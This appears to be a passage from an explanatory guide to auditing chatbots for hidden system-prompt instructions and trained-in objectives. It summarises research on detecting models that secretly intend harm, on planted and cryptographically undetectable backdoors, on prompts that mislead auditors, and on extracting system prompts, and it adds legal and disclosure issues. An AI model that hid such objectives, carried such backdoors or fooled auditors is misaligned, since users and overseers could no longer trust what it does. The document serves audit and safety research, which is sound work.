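Amram gave a chatbot a system prompt saying that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity, so it should act helpfully. The chatbot then answered questions about everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier hands over too much change. After removing any answers that gave the secret away, Amram asked how likely a base model found each remaining answer under two descriptions of the assistant who wrote it. The score for an answer *x* is

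log *P*(*x* | description A) − log *P*(*x* | description B),

where description A might be of an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user, and B of an ordinary one. One answer reveals little, so Amram added up the scores of 30. The total ranked the secretly hostile chatbot above one with no system prompt 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Amram simply asked GPT-4.1 to judge the same answers, it managed 48%, and the model that had written them managed 36%.

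Outsiders could use this method, because it needs only the suspect model's answers and a base model that anyone can download. The base model can come from a different family. A Qwen base model still scored 82% on answers from an Olmo chatbot.

However, the auditor has to supply the descriptions, and vague ones are misleading. A description that mentioned only a hidden intention perfectly separated a chatbot instructed to love owls from one with no system prompt, although the owl prompt contained no hidden intention. It was mostly detecting the presence of a system prompt, which nearly every commercial chatbot has. More specific comparisons are safer. Amram could distinguish a secret wish to harm the user from a secret wish to befriend them 88% of the time. With six candidate prompts, the method identified the right one 50% of the time after ten answers, compared with 17% by chance.

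For Larkmoor, the auditor might compare an assistant instructed to keep complaints away from the regulator with one instructed not to give legal advice. Amram's scores tended to overstate the evidence, so the auditor would first need to test the method on copies of the same model given each instruction. The method is also untested on objectives that come from training.

*Distillation*, training one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher), can reveal such objectives. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, recorded answers to ordinary chat questions from 14 AuditBench models, one for each behaviour. They trained a fresh copy of Llama on each model's answers, then asked teachers and students questions such as what made them different from other AI assistants. Under the system prompt that most strongly encouraged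 disclosure, 22% of the teachers' answers disclosed the hidden behaviour, compared with 65% of the students' answers at the point in training where their rate was highest. Another model, given three random answers, identified at least the subject of the behaviour 38% of the time for teachers and 78% for students.

Prasanna and colleagues also trained a student on a teacher with no planted behaviour. This student hardly ever confessed to 12 of the 14 behaviours, but up to 16.5% of its answers seemed to admit to promoting itself or to making users emotionally attached. It had apparently made up a plausible goal when pressed to name one. An auditor without this control could have mistaken these answers for real confessions.

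The method is much less useful to auditors outside a company. The main experiments used the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible next tokens, and worked best when the student started from the same original model as the teacher. With a smaller, different Llama model as the student, the confession rate was only 18%, lower than the teachers' own. Students of the teachers least likely to confess also had a low rate, 7%. Talaei and colleagues needed similar access for their distillation method, which raised Petri's success rate on the Fanta model from 33% to 100%. They compared the suspect model with its original and trained a small add-on to reproduce the difference. The add-on was too small to copy everything, so it mostly learned the strongest part, the preference for Fanta, and exaggerated it.

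### A backdoor that no test can find

Some secrets are impossible for any black-box audit to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove this for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Their example is a bank that pays a supplier to train software for approving loans. The supplier can deliver a tampered version and keep a secret key. With the key, the supplier can reverse the software's decision on any application by making a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the amount.

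The proof assumes, as modern cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The tampered software checks whether the application contains a valid digital signature, which only someone with the key can produce. Without the key, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can find even one application on which *h* and *h*′ disagree.

So no number of normal answers can prove that a model has no hidden trigger. Larkmoor's auditor could test a million messages and still not rule out a secret phrase that changes the chatbot's behaviour.

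Hidden instructions in real products may still be detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the inputs that set off such a backdoor must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data. A dishonest supplier could sell the altered digits to a few loan applicants, but Larkmoor couldn't use such a backdoor to keep thousands of customers away from the regulator, because customers don't put digital signatures in their complaints. A rule that affects many customers has to react to things they write, and the auditor can write those things too. The auditor still has to guess which of them matter, as in the search for rare triggers described earlier.

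For two simple types of network, though not for large language models, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even someone who can read all the weights can't detect the backdoor. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026), however, Kaneko proves that a defender can reconstruct the rule for a backdoor that an attacker installed only by labelling training examples, the most common kind in research on language models. The defender needs the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. This should help a company investigating its own model after an incident, but not an outsider, who has neither the weights nor the examples.

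### Do planted objectives resemble real ones?

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be too easy to audit. They gave each model a single behaviour in a short burst of training, which tends to leave recognisable traces, while a real tendency might develop gradually from many sources. In other ways the models may be too hard to audit, because the researchers made them deny their behaviour and real deployers don't always take such precautions. Grok readily output its system prompt, and WhatsApp's notes were in the code of public web pages.

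*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses Chinese models in which the researchers planted nothing. These models often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they contain the correct information. On 90 questions, three of the most effective ways to get more truthful answers were having the model continue raw text, showing it examples of truthful answers first, and training it further on honest answers about other subjects. No method eliminated the false answers. Of these three methods, customers could try showing the model examples in a chat window.

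The censored models were also good at judging whether their own answers were false, whereas Amram's chatbot could not recognise its own hidden intention. The tasks are different, since a false statement about Tiananmen appears in the answer, where the model can check it, while a hidden intention behind a helpful answer does not appear in the text.

This is a more realistic test of getting the truth out of a model, but it doesn't show how often auditors would discover the censorship, because Casademunt and colleagues started with 12 subjects they already knew to be sensitive and kept the questions that produced the least accurate answers.

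In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues tested one method on planted and natural behaviours. They trained models on examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small share of the parameters to change, on the theory that a model that already has the tendency will learn it more easily. The method distinguished all seven of the AuditBench models they tried from the original model. It also worked on a fault that nobody had planted, one Qwen model's tendency to claim that it has run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the parameters free to change, the model reached 64% of the score it got with no limit. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an extensive earlier search had not found in this model, the figure was 0%. Auditors can use the method only if they have permission to retrain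 the model and already suspect a specific behaviour, and Kane and colleagues haven't tried it in a realistic audit.

Nearly all of these tests involve objectives trained into the weights, while the best-documented real cases, at WhatsApp and xAI, involved written instructions. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (Daniels, Moodley and colleagues, 2026) shows that prompts can be written to mislead auditors into confident wrong guesses. The 35.5% from AuditBench is therefore not an estimate of the chance that an auditor will find a rule in Larkmoor's system prompt.

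The auditor can get a more relevant figure by running a small planted-objective test. A colleague sets up 20 copies of a support chatbot on the model that Larkmoor probably uses and adds a hidden rule to ten of them, each with a different trigger. The auditor then examines all 20 without knowing which have a rule. If the auditor finds the right rule in six of the ten and reports a nonexistent one in one of the clean copies, the auditor is about six times as likely to report a rule when one exists. That ratio is very uncertain with only ten copies of each kind, but the test uses the same methods and the same kind of hidden rule as the audit, and it includes the false alarms that AuditBench left out.

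## What an auditor may claim, and what more access would settle

Larkmoor's auditor has finished testing and now has to write down what the tests found, without claiming more than the evidence supports.

### Five claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does Larkmoor's auditor have it? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot treats the two kinds of customer differently | A gap on new pairs, in a test planned beforehand, well above the gap for placebo pairs | Yes |
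| The cause lies in Larkmoor's deployment | No such gap in the same model without Larkmoor's text, filters and documents | Yes, if it really is the same model |
| An instruction of roughly this content exists | A line that several extraction methods recover but the bare model never produces, and a replay in which rival instructions fit worse | Probably |
| This is the instruction's text | A copy from the company's own systems, or the company's confirmation | No |
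| Somebody meant the instruction to have this effect | Drafts, messages, approvals or testimony from the people involved | No |

Each claim is usually harder to establish than the one above it, but an auditor can find evidence for them in any order. WhatsApp confirmed that its hidden notes were real instructions, although nobody had shown that the chatbot obeyed them. A filter in the deployment, not an instruction, stopped ChatGPT from printing certain names. An auditor should therefore check each claim separately and not assume that proving the strongest proves the others.

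The word "probably" in the table comes from the earlier calculation, in which the recovered line raised the probability of a rule from 0.65 to about 0.95. A reader who initially trusted Larkmoor had reached only 0.28 before counting that line, and would end up at about 0.80 if the line multiplies the odds by ten. Both readers could accept that Larkmoor's chatbot probably has such a rule, but the more trusting one could fairly object to stating it as fact.

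### Wording the finding

Suppose the auditor's last run had 200 new pairs and showed the large gap from the replay test. In 108 pairs the chatbot named the regulator only to the customer with a sister, and in 8 only to the customer with a lawyer. The finding could read:

> In November 2026 we sent Larkmoor's support chatbot 200 pairs of complaints through its public chat window. The two complaints in each pair differed only in whether the customer mentioned a sister or a lawyer. The chatbot named the telecoms regulator in 160 replies to complaints that mentioned a sister and 60 replies to complaints that mentioned a lawyer, a gap of 50 percentage points (95% interval: 42 to 58). Larkmoor's complaints policy promises this information to every customer with an unresolved complaint. We also tested what we believe is the same model with an ordinary support prompt and found a gap of 2 points.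 In 13 of 20 further sessions, Larkmoor's chatbot produced a line telling it not to name the regulator to customers who mention a lawyer. The model never produced this line without Larkmoor's prompt. Larkmoor's chatbot therefore probably receives an instruction with roughly this content. We do not know the wording, who wrote it or what that person wanted.

A version that overclaims might read:

> Larkmoor has secretly ordered its AI to hide the regulator from customers who threaten to sue. The order reads: "Do not name the regulator if the customer mentions a lawyer." The company wants to keep complaints away from the authorities.

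None of the customers in the test threatened to sue. The chatbot still named the regulator to 30% of those with lawyers, so "hide" is too strong. The quotation marks present a line as the company's own text, though the model may have paraphrased it. "Larkmoor has ordered" attributes to the whole company something that one employee may have added, and the last sentence gives a motive the auditor has no evidence for.

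The second version is also much shorter, and a journalist may well shorten the first into something like it. The auditor can reduce this risk by supplying a short version too, such as "Larkmoor's chatbot often leaves out the regulator when customers mention a lawyer, and a hidden instruction is probably the reason." Wrong accusations can do lasting damage, so Lin and colleagues set a stricter standard for calling an instruction problematic than for calling one protective.

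### Hearing the company's side

There is no settled practice on whether to tell a company before publishing. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report from informal discussions with colleagues that researchers have very different impressions of what companies expect. Telling Larkmoor gives it a chance to correct mistakes, but also a chance to change the chatbot. The auditor should therefore finish the tests and archive the results first, and then send the company:

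- the exact wording of the draft finding
- the prompts and answers from the main run, with times, so that the company can find them in its logs
- questions about which model answered, what text it received, and who wrote any line about lawyers or regulators
- a deadline of perhaps two weeks, and a request to keep the logs and every version of the system prompt

It's worth keeping some of the pairs hidden from the developer. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a developer who knows the test questions can change the answers to those questions and leave the underlying flaw in place. If Larkmoor announces a fix and the gap closes only on the pairs the company has seen, it hasn't fixed the problem.

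Companies tend to give one of three explanations, and the auditor can test each of them.

A "bug" could be almost anything, so the auditor should ask what went wrong. WhatsApp, for example, said its bug was that the public could see the notes. Suppose Larkmoor replies that its search software fetched the wrong help article whenever a customer wrote "lawyer". If that is true, the logs of the auditor's sessions should contain that article, and the gap should close once Larkmoor fixes the search, without any edit to the system prompt.

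If the company blames a rogue employee, the prompt's change history should show who added the line and that nobody approved it. The company should also have written rules that predate the change and that the employee broke. If managers saw the line in March and left it there until the auditor wrote to them in November, it had become the company's rule, even if an employee added it without approval.

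"Emergent behaviour" means that nobody wrote such an instruction and that the gap arose from training, perhaps in combination with harmless text in the prompt. If so, the full prompt should contain nothing about regulators, and the model should still show the gap when given only the harmless parts. Larkmoor can check this by deleting one part of the prompt at a time and rerunning the pairs. The auditor already found that the gap nearly disappeared with an ordinary support prompt, which is some evidence against this explanation. xAI gave a similar explanation for Grok's searches for Elon Musk's opinions, which was more plausible because it fitted what outsiders had already found.

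The company's silence isn't evidence for any of these explanations. Providers often don't answer such questions, as Chauvin and colleagues found when they asked about suspected model changes.

### What more access would settle

Nearly all of these checks need records that only the company has. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too limited for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so they easily miss rare failures. They can't study a filter separately from the model behind it, and their results depend on which questions they thought to ask. Larkmoor's auditor had all of these problems.

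Casper and colleagues distinguish two deeper kinds of access. With *white-box access*, auditors can examine a model's weights and internal activations and can retrain the model. With *outside-the-box access*, they get information about how the company built and deployed the system, such as code, training data, documentation and internal test results. Outside-the-box access is usually more useful for investigating a suspected instruction.

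The full system prompt would show whether it contains the line about regulators and how that line is worded. The auditor would also need the tool descriptions and help articles, since the line could be there instead, and the change history, since a prompt can change within days. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) traces the edits that xAI made to one of Grok's prompts in July 2025. On 9 July, xAI deleted a line encouraging politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and on 12 July it added a line with nearly the same meaning. Someone who had only a copy from 10 July would have thought that xAI had dropped the idea.

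Logs would show what the chatbot received in each of the auditor's sessions, including any help articles, and whether a filter changed the answer. They would also show how many real customers got incomplete answers, which no test with invented customers can measure. Because the logs contain private complaints, Larkmoor would have to remove personal details or run the searches itself while the auditor watched.

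Access to the weights would help mainly if the bare model also shows the gap, which would suggest that the gap comes from training. Larkmoor probably couldn't supply the weights, because it rents the model from a developer.

Only the people involved, and what they wrote to each other, can show what somebody intended. Messages written at the time are better evidence than interviews, since employees may misremember or want to protect themselves.

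Companies worry that auditors with this much access could leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests on the weights through an interface that prevents copying, having them work in secure rooms, and using legal safeguards from audits in other industries. They also note that Google, while lobbying the EU in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. This is often true for checking how a system behaves, but such tests can't confirm the exact wording of an instruction.

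Black-box testing has advantages that documents lack. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, consider it the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system that people use. It also works whatever is inside the system and is easy to repeat. A company could show an auditor a prompt that is out of date, or one that the model largely ignores, while the answers in the chat window are the ones customers actually get. (This assumes that the company doesn't recognise the auditor and treat them differently.)

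Outside testing also needs no permission. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that personal connections help people get into companies' access programmes. A company can end such access after an unwelcome result, so it makes sense to test from outside first and then ask for the documents that would explain the results. Auditors should also state what access they had. Casper and colleagues stress that readers can't interpret the results properly without knowing this.

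### Should system prompts be secret?

Deployers have reasons to keep their prompts private. Someone who knows the safety rules may find it easier to get around them, and competitors could copy a prompt that took months to write. Lin and colleagues call this secrecy "partly legitimate", even though they want much more scrutiny of prompts. But when prompts are private, users can't tell whether a chatbot is working for them or for the company. Neumann and colleagues note that users may also mistake the effects of an instruction for the model's own character.

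Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people and found that 67.9% definitely wanted some transparency about system prompts, 21.1% said it depended on the situation, and 11% didn't want any. One participant feared that a prompt "could reflect the company's agenda". Lin and colleagues cite this survey for the claim that nearly 90% of users demand greater transparency, but that figure includes everyone who said it depended on the situation. Even if the participants were typical of users, the 67.9% would have a margin of error of about 9 points because the sample was so small.

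The participants also saw valid general arguments against transparency, with 72.5% accepting security risks and more than half accepting the potential for misuse. They cared least about protecting companies' brands and shielding them from legal liability. For the start of a new chat, summaries were more popular than the complete text, and people who want access to a prompt wouldn't necessarily read thousands of words of it.

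The arguments for secrecy are stronger for some lines of a prompt than for others. If Larkmoor published its instruction to offer a £10 credit before discussing a refund, customers would turn down the credit, so the company has a commercial reason to hide it. The argument for hiding a line against naming the regulator is weaker, because attackers and competitors would gain nothing from knowing it. A company could publish most of its prompt and withhold the parts that protect against misuse. Secrecy works better against ordinary customers than against determined attackers, who can often extract at least part of the text.

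Lin and colleagues propose a compromise in which companies submit their prompts to independent auditors before launch. The auditors would keep the text confidential and check it against common standards for issues such as manipulation and conflicts of interest. Prompts that passed could get a public certificate, and companies whose prompts failed would get a detailed report on what to fix.

This would probably have caught a line like the suspected one at Larkmoor. But xAI's edits in July 2025 show how quickly a certificate could go out of date, so the auditors would have to review every later change. The method also leaves out instructions that define a product's basic function, and a travel company might argue that listing partner fares first is how its fare search works. Reading the prompt wouldn't show how the chatbot responds to it, so the review should include paired prompts. The auditors'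 independence would also be a problem if the companies chose and paid them.

### What companies must disclose

Outsiders normally cannot demand to see a company's system prompt, but some developers publish theirs voluntarily. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, March 2026) reported that xAI publishes the prompts for Grok's chat assistant, its assistant on X and its API, and that Anthropic publishes those for Claude's web and mobile apps. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not published theirs. Published prompts let outsiders follow changes in policy. For example, Neumann and colleagues noticed that within months Claude's prompt went from allowing some creative writing on sexual or violent themes to ruling out graphic sexual or violent content.

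In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must tell the EU's AI Office how they intend these models to behave, including what the system prompt is. Chan argues that they must submit the prompts for all of their own products that use the model. The code probably doesn't cover prompts written by other companies that build on the model, so the AI Office wouldn't get Larkmoor's. Signatories also don't have to give the prompts to the public. To check that a submitted prompt is really in use, Chan suggests comparing it with versions that outsiders have extracted, though these can be unreliable. The European Commission's power to request information and access to models started on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

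In July 2025, President Trump ordered that AI models bought by the US federal government be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) set out how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or system, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers.

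System prompts are not on that list. If an agency decides it needs more information, it may ask for them and for the results of bias tests, such as the memo's example of a test using pairs of political prompts. It may also ask resellers what filters or prompts they have added. Agencies should avoid demanding the weights where practicable. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The Department of Energy (2026) sent its buyers a letter on the new rules in May. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget extends it, and it gives the public no right to see anything. The order covers only what developers do intentionally, so an agency that found a political gap with paired prompts would still have to establish the hardest claim in the auditor's table to prove that a developer had broken it.

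The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers some rights to data from very large platforms and search engines. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that officially vetted researchers will be able to request data for studying systemic risks, such as effects on elections. The research group AlgorithmWatch already uses this right to study whether Google's AI summaries reduce the number of people who visit news sites.

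It is unclear how far this right extends to ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, because the Commission classified it as a search engine and many chats involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a related system whose risks OpenAI must also assess. Nobody has tested whether researchers could request ChatGPT's system prompt. Researchers without vetting have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on the service, which is useful for studying social media posts but less so for chatbots, because most chatbot conversations are private. None of this would help Larkmoor's auditor, because the list covers only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

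### Legal risks for auditors

Many websites ban false information and fake accounts in their terms of service, and an auditor who invents customers may break those terms. In the US, researchers feared that this could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization". Christian Sandvig, who led the paper *Auditing Algorithms*, and several others challenged the law in 2016. By the end of the case, only two plaintiffs remained, the computer scientists Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, who wanted to create fictitious job seekers and vacancies to test hiring websites for discrimination.

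In March 2020, a judge in the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The judge reasoned that such terms are long, change often and give people too little warning of what could send them to prison. Treating every breach as a crime would risk turning each website into "its own criminal jurisdiction". To commit the crime, somebody would have to bypass an authentication gate, such as a password check. Wilson and Mislove planned to use their own accounts and pay any fees, so their research was legal under the Act. The judge therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether the law violated their right to free speech.

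Despite the ruling, companies may still be able to sue researchers for breaching their terms. The judge didn't decide whether it could be a crime to continue after receiving a company's cease-and-desist letter. The decision also doesn't bind courts outside the District of Columbia, as the law firm ZwillGen (2020) points out. A later Supreme Court decision, *Van Buren v. United States*, also interpreted the Act narrowly. The ACLU, which had brought the Sandvig case and so was not neutral, welcomed the Supreme Court's decision in its *Statement on Supreme Court Decision Removing Hurdles to Online Civil Rights Testing* as making clear that breaking a website's terms is not enough for liability under the Act.

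Extracting a system prompt may be legally riskier than sending paired prompts, since *Sandvig v. Barr* was about invented profiles, not text that a company wants to keep private. Larkmoor's customers pay in pounds, so its auditor would also need advice on British law.

Losing an account is a more immediate risk than prosecution. Longpre and colleagues report that companies have suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They propose a legal safe harbour, in which companies promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow agreed disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbour, in which companies agree not to suspend these researchers' accounts. Universities or non-profits could decide who qualifies, to stop people from using research as an excuse for misuse. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for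 such protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

Some companies may now offer this voluntarily. In January 2026, the security company HackerOne launched a standard agreement that companies can use to authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne's legal chief told CyberScoop that the agreement builds on a US Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security research and extends the idea to AI. The agreement protects auditors only from companies that have adopted it. Larkmoor's auditor would also have to check whether it covers a test for unequal treatment, since unequal treatment is not a security flaw in the usual sense.
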